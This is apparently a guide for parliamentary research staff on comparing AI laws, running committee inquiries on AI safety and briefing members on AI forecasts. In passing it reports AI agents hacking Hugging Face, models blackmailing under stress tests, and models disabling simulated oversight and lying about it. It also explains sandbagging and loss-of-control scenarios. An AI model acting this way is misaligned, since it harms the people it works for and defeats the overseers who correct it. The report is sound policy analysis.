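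Staffing is a further reason for doubt. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Yicai article also quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

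The law may have an effect even without fines. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice and the formal powers as a fallback. These talks may change what companies do, but outsiders can't easily tell because the talks are private.

China has the longest record. Its internet regulator had accepted filings from 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. In June 2025 it announced that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products. Both figures are the regulator's own. They cover public services and their content, so they are not evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model inside a company.

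In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI disputed this. It would be inaccurate for a member to cite the allegation as enforcement. The state's emergency services office is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, which should give the first official sign of whether companies use the reporting system.

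### Can Washington override California and New York?

As of late November 2026, nobody had overridden state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces a year of attempts, none of them a statute. The article was written to promote a conference panel with Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and opposes the attempts. It therefore gives his arguments more room than the administration's, but its dates are still useful.

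- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- 20 March 2026: the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- 14 May: Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The Justice Department and xAI had sued, but no court had ruled.
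- 1 July: the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this.
- 19 November: Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a plan to let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still binds developers and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. But a state can weaken its own law under pressure without losing in court, as Colorado did. Staff who rely on a state law should follow the state's legislature as closely as the lawsuits.

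Congress could override state AI laws, which the president can't do. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

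Trahan's November plan would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress gave companies five days to report an incident, presumably New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply and the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. It is not yet clear who would decide which law protects people more when one sets a shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a minimum more likely than a ban on state rules, but the Senate and the president would also have to agree.

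### Bills, promises and guidelines

The UK has promised more than it has enacted. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, when a member of the Lords asked about the dangers of superintelligence, a minister replied that existing regulators deal with most AI "at the point of use". The reply, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions the AI Security Institute's work with other countries but does not mention a bill.

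The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' consent. It has no statutory power to demand access or delay a release, so a company can legally refuse. In March 2025, Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill that would create an AI authority, but it had no government backing. Private members' bills lapse when the parliamentary session ends, so anyone citing this one should check whether it has been reintroduced.

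China's 2023 generative AI measures are binding, and companies that break them can face penalties under other laws. China's 2025 labelling measures are also binding, and require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes the 2023 measures as "an administrative guideline" rather than a formal legislative act. They are not a legislative act, since government agencies issued them, but "guideline" is misleading. A researcher who relied on that wording would group China with countries that have voluntary principles.

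China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This belongs in the log as a statement of intent, because the government listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and no such law followed. The promise of life-cycle standards is more interesting, because the 2023 measures exclude systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

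### Where the usual summaries fail

Of the six, the EU has the most complete binding duties for frontier models and the clearest power to take one off the market. But it has barely used its powers, and it may not be able to apply them to models still in testing. The common claim that the EU regulates AI, the United States doesn't and China controls it is most accurate about the EU.

Congress has done little to regulate AI, but American companies still have to follow state and foreign rules. By May 2025, Congress had passed fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI, nearly half of them as parts of spending or defence laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California and exceed the revenue threshold in the state's AI law. They must also comply with the EU's AI Act if they sell in the EU.

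The claim that "China controls AI" is accurate for chatbots that Chinese companies want to offer the public, but it is a poor description of what happens when a company trains a powerful model for its own researchers or publishes one for people abroad to download. China's binding rules also contain less than California's on the risks that worry the campaign group, such as loss of control.

South Korea's AI law, like the EU's, singles out high-risk uses and models trained with large amounts of computing power. But its maximum fine is about $20,000, hundreds of times less than the €15 million that the EU can impose on even a small developer.

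The UK and Japan are both called "light-touch", for nearly opposite reasons. Japan's AI law mostly sets up a strategy and has no penalties. The UK has no AI law, but some of its regulators can impose large fines. In January 2026, both countries responded to sexualised images of real people that users had made with the chatbot Grok on X. Japanese officials asked X to improve its safeguards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. That is a higher percentage than the EU can impose on a frontier developer under the AI Act.

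### A note to the member

This invented note uses rows 4, 8 and 10 of the grid to answer the question that the company and the campaign group disagree about.

> **Note for the member, 5 December 2026**
>
> You asked whether any other country makes AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and give a regulator the results. The EU comes close. Its AI Act requires companies to test these models (Article 55) and to give regulators the results on request (Article 53). It doesn't say that testing must finish before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code that does. The EU has been able to impose fines since August, but we know of none so far. South Korea requires companies to assess the risks of very large models and report to a ministry, but it won't fine anyone before late January 2027. China requires an assessment before public release,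 mainly of what a chatbot says. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and a summary of their risk assessments, but doesn't set the tests. We found no such duty in US federal law, the UK or Japan. The company's letter is therefore misleading, and the campaign group's "several countries" is an exaggeration. You can safely say, "The EU already requires companies to test their most powerful models and show regulators the results if asked," but not that the EU approves models before release. We checked the EU text as amended on 27 July 2026. A Korean speaker should check the Korean law before you quote it. We will check both again on the morning of the vote.

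## Taking expert evidence in a committee inquiry

A committee can examine claims that a statute can't settle, such as the campaign group's claim that people could lose control of AI within a few years. It can publicly question the people who make these claims, then ask the companies to respond. Two UK parliamentary committees did this and published reports on AI in late 2026. One took 14 months, and the other published its report 36 days after its first hearing.

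### How an inquiry works

Most parliaments follow roughly the same order. In the UK, the steps are:

1. The committee publishes its terms of reference, the questions it wants to answer.
2. It calls for written evidence, which anyone may send by a deadline.
3. Its clerks, who are permanent staff, suggest witnesses. Members add names and decide whom to invite.
4. Members question the witnesses, usually from a brief that staff have written, and the committee publishes a transcript.
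5. Staff draft a report under the chair's direction.
6. Members go through the draft in private, propose changes and agree a text.
7. The committee publishes the report.
8. The government replies to the recommendations, normally within two months.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, followed this order in the inquiry behind its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) held its first hearing the day before it announced its inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

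| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether existing law protects human rights from AI | AI adoption, safety and governance, with no end date |
| First step | Launch in July 2025 | Hearing on 13 October 2026 |
| Written evidence | More than 70 submissions | Separate calls on particular subjects, not one general call |
| Oral evidence | Ten sessions | Three panels on the first day |
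| Text agreed | 9 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Report published | 14 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Government reply due | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-January 2027 |

Step 6 is the hardest for outsiders to observe. In October 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee was finalising its third interim report on AI when *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (Brennan, 2026) reported an allegation that some members had tried to weaken the text. Without the versions before and after the changes, readers can't tell whether members were protecting a company or cutting an unsupported claim. In the UK, the formal minutes record any amendment that members put to a vote, but there is no record of compromises they reach beforehand.

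### A hearing first, an inquiry second

The business committee had not planned to study AI safety when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. techUK's *Priorities for growth* (2026), a note by a trade association for technology companies, lists the committee's seven priorities for the year, which included AI's effect on jobs but not its safety.

Another Commons committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reacted first. On 4 September, its chair, Chi Onwurah, sent the AI minister a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), with four questions about the hack and four about a possible conflict of interest at a public research agency. She gave the minister two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish the answer.

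A letter takes perhaps a day to write, but a minister can easily avoid the question. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to the same minister on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, enclosing a newspaper article, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Questioning in person seems to have worked better. After the October hearing, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

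On 22 September, the committee published its invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with three possible questions (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). These were whether the law should require safety testing before release, whether companies accepted mandatory incident reporting, and what would stop competition from lowering safety standards. The companies had three weeks to find out the answers, but also to rehearse them. The committee had chosen some of its main subjects before any of these witnesses spoke, since testing and incident reporting both became headings in the final report. They were obvious subjects after the summer's hacks, so this is weak evidence that members had already made up their minds.

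The choice of witnesses is harder to reconstruct. Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that the committee had invited Jacob Coxon, but he was not on the committee's agenda, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). An agenda doesn't show whether a missing witness declined, couldn't travel or was replaced.

The committee met in private for 45 minutes and then heard three panels:

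- At 2 pm, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, with the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving.
- At 3 pm, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.
- At 4 pm, the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants.

The House of Commons Library had published a neutral briefing, Rough's *AI safety* (2026), the day before, so members could prepare from it.

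The former employees gave evidence first, so members could put it to the companies within the hour. This was especially useful for second-hand claims. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, one former OpenAI researcher told MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. A committee can hear such evidence, which a court might refuse, and then ask Anthropic about it. But the former employees did not speak again after the companies, so the committee would have had to write to them for a reply.

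Each of the first two panels had an hour for four witnesses, or about 15 minutes each including questions. At least three of the four company witnesses ran policy teams. They could explain which rules their employers would accept, but an engineer who ran a safety test is better placed to explain how it works. When a committee invites a company, it can ask for an engineer.

### Ten gaps and five approaches

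The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety:

1. No definition of acceptable harms and risks.
2. No statutory power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
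6. No mandatory incident reporting.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.
9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee thinks five approaches may all be needed together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation with a convention on AI safety. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

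The gaps are the more useful part of the report because a member can turn "no mandatory incident reporting" into an amendment, while "a digital rights framework" would need its own inquiry. The committee spends about 14 pages on the ten gaps and two each on the harm-prevention duty, digital rights and international work, and it has no chapter on criminal penalties. However, it calls this the first in a series of reports, and it opened a call for evidence on the convention the same day.

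The gap on whistleblowers matches what the former employees described. Kokotajlo told MPs of feeling pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and alleged that some internal research and forecasts had been kept from publication. Adler said people at OpenAI had resisted calling its technology "dangerous", but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since Adler left in late 2024. This evidence is first-hand, but it is old and concerns one company. Most staff at these companies work in the United States, where British employment law would probably not protect them.

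The gap on acceptable risk matches Kokotajlo's statement that risk tolerance across the industry is "catastrophically high". If companies accept too much risk, someone else has to set the limit, and the committee concludes that the government should do this and Parliament should hold it to account. But "catastrophically high" doesn't give a minister a specific limit to write into law.

Readers can use the question numbers in the footnotes to check whether testimony led to a recommendation, since matching subjects alone don't prove it. UK committees number questions consecutively through an inquiry, so low numbers refer to questions put to early witnesses. The committee cites questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 for its central claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks. Members probably put all of these to the first panel, before the companies gave evidence.

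The formal reply is not due until January, but the prime minister has already responded to some of the same points. On 30 November, Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks with rapid incident reports, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. His *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) came out the same day.

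Byrne wrote that the committee's report had set out many of these principles, and two of them correspond to gaps 3 and 6. But Burnham attributed the announcement to advice from the AI Security Institute and talks with AI companies and other leaders. The principles also don't mention legislation, liability or whistleblowers. It would therefore be wrong for a member to say that the government has accepted the report.

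### Two experts at one session

On 17 December 2025, the human rights committee questioned its two best-known opposing witnesses together. Ethan Mollick studies AI's effects on work and education at the University of Pennsylvania, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody should build superintelligence. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), is uncorrected, meaning that neither the members nor the witnesses had had a chance to correct it.

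Members mostly put the same question to each witness in turn. Both said no when asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves. Mollick said companies want to grow and can't foresee everything such a general technology will affect. Yampolskiy said even trustworthy companies would not know how to control what they were building.

Sir Desmond Swayne asked Yampolskiy and Mollick how concerned they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and Mollick said four or five. Yampolskiy later said their average was about eight, which matches neither answer. A committee reporting such a disagreement should give both numbers and the reasons for them. It should also say what the scale measures, because a five could mean moderate worry or an even chance of catastrophe.

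Lord Murray asked a better question when he asked what each witness expected over ten years and with what certainty. Mollick declined to put a probability on superintelligence and recommended planning for several scenarios. Yampolskiy gave a figure of 90%, but he had just described human-level AI, superintelligence, free labour and record unemployment, so it is unclear which of these the figure covered, and nobody asked him.

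Members also left other technical claims unchallenged. Yampolskiy said that no AI company had published even "a rigorous blog post" on how it would control superintelligence. Baroness Lawrence replied, "That is scary stuff", and the chair asked about regulation elsewhere. Mollick said that "almost every technology that is out there is instantly released". Nobody questioned that either, although companies use some models internally before releasing them. Eleven months later, the business committee listed weak controls on this internal use as one of its ten gaps.

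Members can't be expected to know the research literature, but staff can follow up in writing. An invented letter to the companies might read:

> Professor Yampolskiy told us that no company has published a rigorous explanation of how it would control superintelligence. If you have, please send it to us. If not, what evidence would you need before training a system that might require one? Please reply by 16 January. We will publish your answer.

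Putting the two professors together also produced less debate than the committee might have hoped. Mollick called near-term harms and existential risk "different conversations", did not claim to be able to measure the second, and told members not to let a five discourage them from listening to "the 11s". To test Yampolskiy's case, the committee needed someone who had studied it closely and rejected it.

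In the last question, Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations, and this did produce answers a committee could use. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development. Mollick wanted a fast-moving policy body that stays close to the newest models, and public investment in a few areas such as education.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the final report's recommendation to prohibit very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee also wants broad principles in statute, with the detail in codes that officials can update faster. Both proposals resemble what the two professors asked for, but the ideas may have come from elsewhere, since the committee held nine other sessions and had a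 specialist adviser, the law professor Karen Yeung.

By then, the committee's membership had changed. Only three of the six members who attended the December session were among the twelve whom the Joint Committee on Human Rights listed when it published its report. The other nine would have had to rely on the transcript, the recording or the staff's draft. This is a less obvious drawback of a 14-month inquiry, and one reason for members to raise earlier evidence in later sessions. Baroness Chakrabarti did this in a session published by UK Parliament, when she told a minister that several witnesses wanted developers to manage risks from the design stage.

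Another parliamentary committee had reached a very different view in 2024. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the government was exaggerating threats to human existence and should concentrate on near-term dangers such as cyberattacks. Models improved a great deal in the two and a half years between the reports, so a member who quotes either one should give its date.

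### From closed forums to a ten-hour hearing

The US Senate first tried a private format, the nine *AI Insight Forums* that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held in autumn 2023. Senators met company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups, and four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024. A closed session can let people speak more frankly and discuss security weaknesses that they shouldn't describe in public. But outsiders couldn't watch the questioning, so they couldn't tell which claims held up. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others objected to the secrecy.

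The House of Representatives chose a broad inquiry. Its bipartisan task force, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published a 253-page report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). Lawfare notes that the task force's work ended when it delivered the report, so it could not follow up on any of its recommendations. The business committee in London, by contrast, plans to track its own recommendations and return to unanswered questions. Some of the task force's knowledge stayed in the House with its members, and Obernolte later helped draft the FRONTIER Act.

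On 5 October 2026, New York City's council took evidence on AI risks for just over ten hours, in one of the year's longest public hearings. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* counts 106 speakers, an average of less than six minutes each. BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director testified at the hearing, offers the full transcript free and tells users to check quotations against the video.

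Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a number, so failing to give one isn't evidence that a company is hiding something. It would be more useful for a committee to ask which test result would make a company delay a release, and who has the authority to delay it.

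Kokotajlo appears to have testified in New York too, eight days before speaking in London. Few people have left a frontier developer and are willing to criticise it in public, so different legislatures tend to hear from the same people. If two committees reach the same conclusion from the same witness, a third should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

### Choices to make and signs to look for

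Most of these choices have a reasonable case on both sides. The last column shows what a reader of the published report can check.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option | Warning sign in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or open-ended subject | Witnesses know what to address | The committee can respond to events | Recommendations on subjects that no witness discussed |
| Open call or invited evidence | Unknown experts can come forward | Weeks faster | Few submissions, or many with the same wording |
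| Opponents together or apart | They can correct each other | Each has time to make a full case | A serious allegation with no reply from its target |
| Public or private session | Outsiders can check the claims | Witnesses can discuss secrets | "We heard" without a name or question number |
| Speed or breadth | The report arrives before the decision | More views and more checking | A broad conclusion that rests on one panel |
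| Unanimous or divided report | Harder for a government to dismiss | Members can keep sharp wording | Vague verbs such as "consider", or close votes in the minutes |

The witness list at the back of a report is the quickest way to check whether a committee heard a range of views. Of the eleven people on the business committee's October agenda, the four most likely to dispute the former employees' warnings all represented AI companies. None of the eleven was an independent sceptic, such as an academic who thinks the warnings are overblown. Campaign groups also brief members in private, which a witness list doesn't show. Swayne came to the December session with an unsolicited copy of a book against superintelligence and admitted to having read only the introduction.

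The business committee says in the opening pages that AI could add "up to" £38 billion a year to the economy, based on estimates that it could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The £38 billion comes from the top of that range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion.

A press release can make stronger claims than the report it announces. In the press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said that nowhere in the world had a "fit for purpose" approach to AI law. In the report, the committee suggests that the EU's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for duties on developers. A member preparing a speech should quote the report, because the whole committee agreed its text and only Sobel made the statement.

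## Preparing a briefing on the long-term consequences of advanced AI

A committee hearing leaves members with warnings, denials and the occasional percentage. The research service then has to turn these into a few pages that members of every party will accept as fair, about events that haven't happened and may never happen. The work is easier in a fixed order:

1. Name the decision that the briefing serves.
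2. Define the event, or *milestone*, that people are forecasting.
3. Separate what somebody has observed from what somebody expects.
4. Give the range of views and say who holds them.
5. Explain how each risk would come about.
6. Say what evidence would change the picture.

### From a vague question to a checkable one

Staff should ask what the member has to decide, because a question as broad as "What will superintelligence mean for the country?" has no useful answer. For the amendment on testing frontier models, the long-term question is fairly narrow: when should the duty to test start, and how soon should the legislature review it? If far more capable models may arrive in 2027, a duty that starts in 2029 could miss them, but companies can have longer to prepare if those models are 25 years away.

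Staff then have to define "far more capable". People use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean anything from a very good office assistant to a machine that outdoes every expert alive. With a good definition, people who disagree about the future can later agree on whether the event has happened.

The third step is harder than it looks, because a good deal of the evidence lies somewhere between observation and forecast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic, according to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. It wanted to know how much faster the company's research had become. Four statements that a member might hear this winter have very different standing:

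| Statement | What it is | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about three hours | Measurement | METR's test tasks, May 2026 |
| Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to | Estimate | METR's judgement, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | Guess | METR's judgement |
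| AI will replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 | Forecast | Other people's models, which rely on the two rows above |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its broad conclusions publicly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. No legislature can check METR's estimate, so a briefing should say "METR estimates" whenever it cites it.

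Staff should also take the baseline from METR's own text, because accounts of the same estimate describe it differently. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), compared the company's speed with a year earlier, while forecasters compared it with the "historical rate".

### Three dates for three different events

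In November 2026, a legislator could have read three different predictions from serious people for when the big change from advanced AI would come: 2027, 2040 and 2050.

The earliest of the three forecast dates is from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates sharply forward, mainly because of METR's estimate. The middle date is from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The latest date is from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

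| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute | Ege Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 10 November 2026 | Survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| First event | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | AI speeds up its own research so much that it surpasses every human expert |
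| Forecast | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | 10–20% within three years |
| Second event | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | None | "Full automation" |
| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | None | Median 2040 |

Averaging 2027, 2040 and 2050 gives 2039, which isn't anyone's best guess for any of these events. AI could replace a laboratory's researchers years before it could do every accountant's job. To meet the institute's definition of AGI, a product on the market must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. "Full automation" sounds broader still, since it probably includes physical work.

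The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that the event happens before 2100, a condition people tend to leave out. The institute's own heading omits it, giving "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The median expert puts the chance of the event happening before 2100 at 80%. Multiplying the figures gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the event becomes more likely than not sometime after 2050.

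The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, because the event it had to predict was the moment when most panellists agree that AGI exists. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report after critics found an error in how it presented one.

A member can fairly compare one pair of numbers, which are estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports that Erdil puts this chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, though Erdil's own words in the conversation were "maybe 10–20%". The two therefore disagree much less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Both think the chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

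### Why the forecasters disagree

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI without needing more computer chips. A decade of progress might fit into six months if each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough, but the loop would die out if the easy improvements run out or if research turns out to need large, slow experiments. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence so far to be very confident of a long run of such improvements. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that large acceleration would probably follow.

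Other well-known people fall on either side of these two. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Patel, who interviews researchers for a living, would have said in early 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. The writer Ramez Naam made the sceptics' case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes AI self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

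A briefing should name forecasters who have a stake in AI policy and say what that stake is. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post as their forecast. Erdil works for a company that would have to stop under a pause. Neither fact makes a forecast wrong, but members will find out and should hear it from staff first.

The briefing could also include a sentence on the forecasters' record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Few forecasters publish their misses like this. But their dates have also moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August,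 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that little had changed. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now believe is under way.

When forecasters see something they thought very unlikely, they ought to change their minds. A reader might also doubt the observation, particularly when most of the evidence behind it is secret. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's account of its own work, and one mistake in those sources could shift nearly all the dates.

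### The paragraph for the member

All this has to fit into something that a member can read in a corridor. Here is an invented version, for an amendment whose testing duty would start in January 2029:

> The dates you have heard, current as of 5 December 2026, refer to different events, so an average of them would not be meaningful. The AI Futures Project, which wants development paused or slowed, thinks AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert within three years, and a middle estimate of 2040 for full automation. Experts surveyed last spring gave an 80% chance that AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job this century, with a middle estimate of 2050 if it does. Your duty would start after the change it is meant to prepare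 for if the first forecast is right, but probably before it under the other two. The first forecast would be more credible if outside evaluators found a speed-up like Anthropic's at a second company, and less credible if Anthropic's faded by next summer.

Staff leave out the last sentence more often than any other. The member can use it to decide when to ask again, and it gives the research service something to log and watch, much like a start date in a foreign law.

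A company's own thresholds are worth recording in that log. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. A member can understand that METR and Anthropic disagree about whether the threshold was crossed without following the technical argument.

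### How each risk would come about

Members can't make much use of a probability if they can't picture what would happen, so for each risk, staff should set out the steps that would lead to it and mark those that have already occurred. The table below draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers evidence up to the end of November 2025. For passive loss of control, it also draws on a House of Lords Library briefing.

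| Risk | How it would happen | What people had observed | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active loss of control | An AI system can evade oversight, tends to do so, and has access that lets it | In tests, models switched off simulated oversight and gave false accounts of it | Whether systems will ever have all the abilities needed, and whether monitoring would catch them |
| Passive loss of control | People hand over decisions that are too fast or complex to check, partly because competitors do | People trusting AI output with too little scrutiny | How much organisations will hand over |
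| Biological weapons | A model gives a novice expert-level help | Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule this out | How far the need for materials still stops people |
| Job losses | AI takes over many kinds of office work | No effect on total employment, but signs of weaker demand for junior staff in some occupations | Whether new jobs will replace the old ones |

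Setting out the steps also guards against the common error of overestimating a risk because every step sounds plausible. If three things must go wrong, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is one in eight. Stopping there would underestimate the risk, because one in eight would be the chance for one system, and several companies will build many systems.

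### The House of Lords Library's briefing

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords debated what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had asked for the debate after the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, mentioned future AI systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library wrote members a briefing that takes about 15 minutes to read.

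The Library's account of loss of control is clear and fairly complete. It distinguishes passive from active loss of control, and systems designed to be hard to control from systems that pursue the wrong goal by accident. It explains *sandbagging*, in which a system hides what it can do by underperforming on a test. It also keeps the qualifiers that journalists tend to drop. For example, it says that models resorted to blackmail while researchers were stress-testing them in a hypothetical company.

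The Library describes the uncertainty in words, without probabilities or dates. It says experts agree that current systems can't undermine human control but disagree about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. This was a defensible choice for a short debate with no vote on a bill, but a member who wanted to know whether the risk might be 2 years away or 50 would have needed another source.

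The briefing gives dissent the least space. One sentence mentions a debate about whether superintelligence could threaten human existence, and only the footnote gives a name on each side. The Library then summarises proposals from four organisations, including the campaign group ControlAI, all of which want more precautions. None of them thinks the danger is overblown, and nobody in the briefing argues that the burdens of a new law would outweigh its benefits. Every statement has a source, but a peer who opposed legislation would have found little to use and might reasonably have thought the briefing less than even-handed.

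Ten of the first 18 footnotes in the Library's briefing cite the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so a member who read both documents would have learned very little from their agreement. The next edition came out a few weeks after the debate, but the Library added newer evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, published three weeks before.

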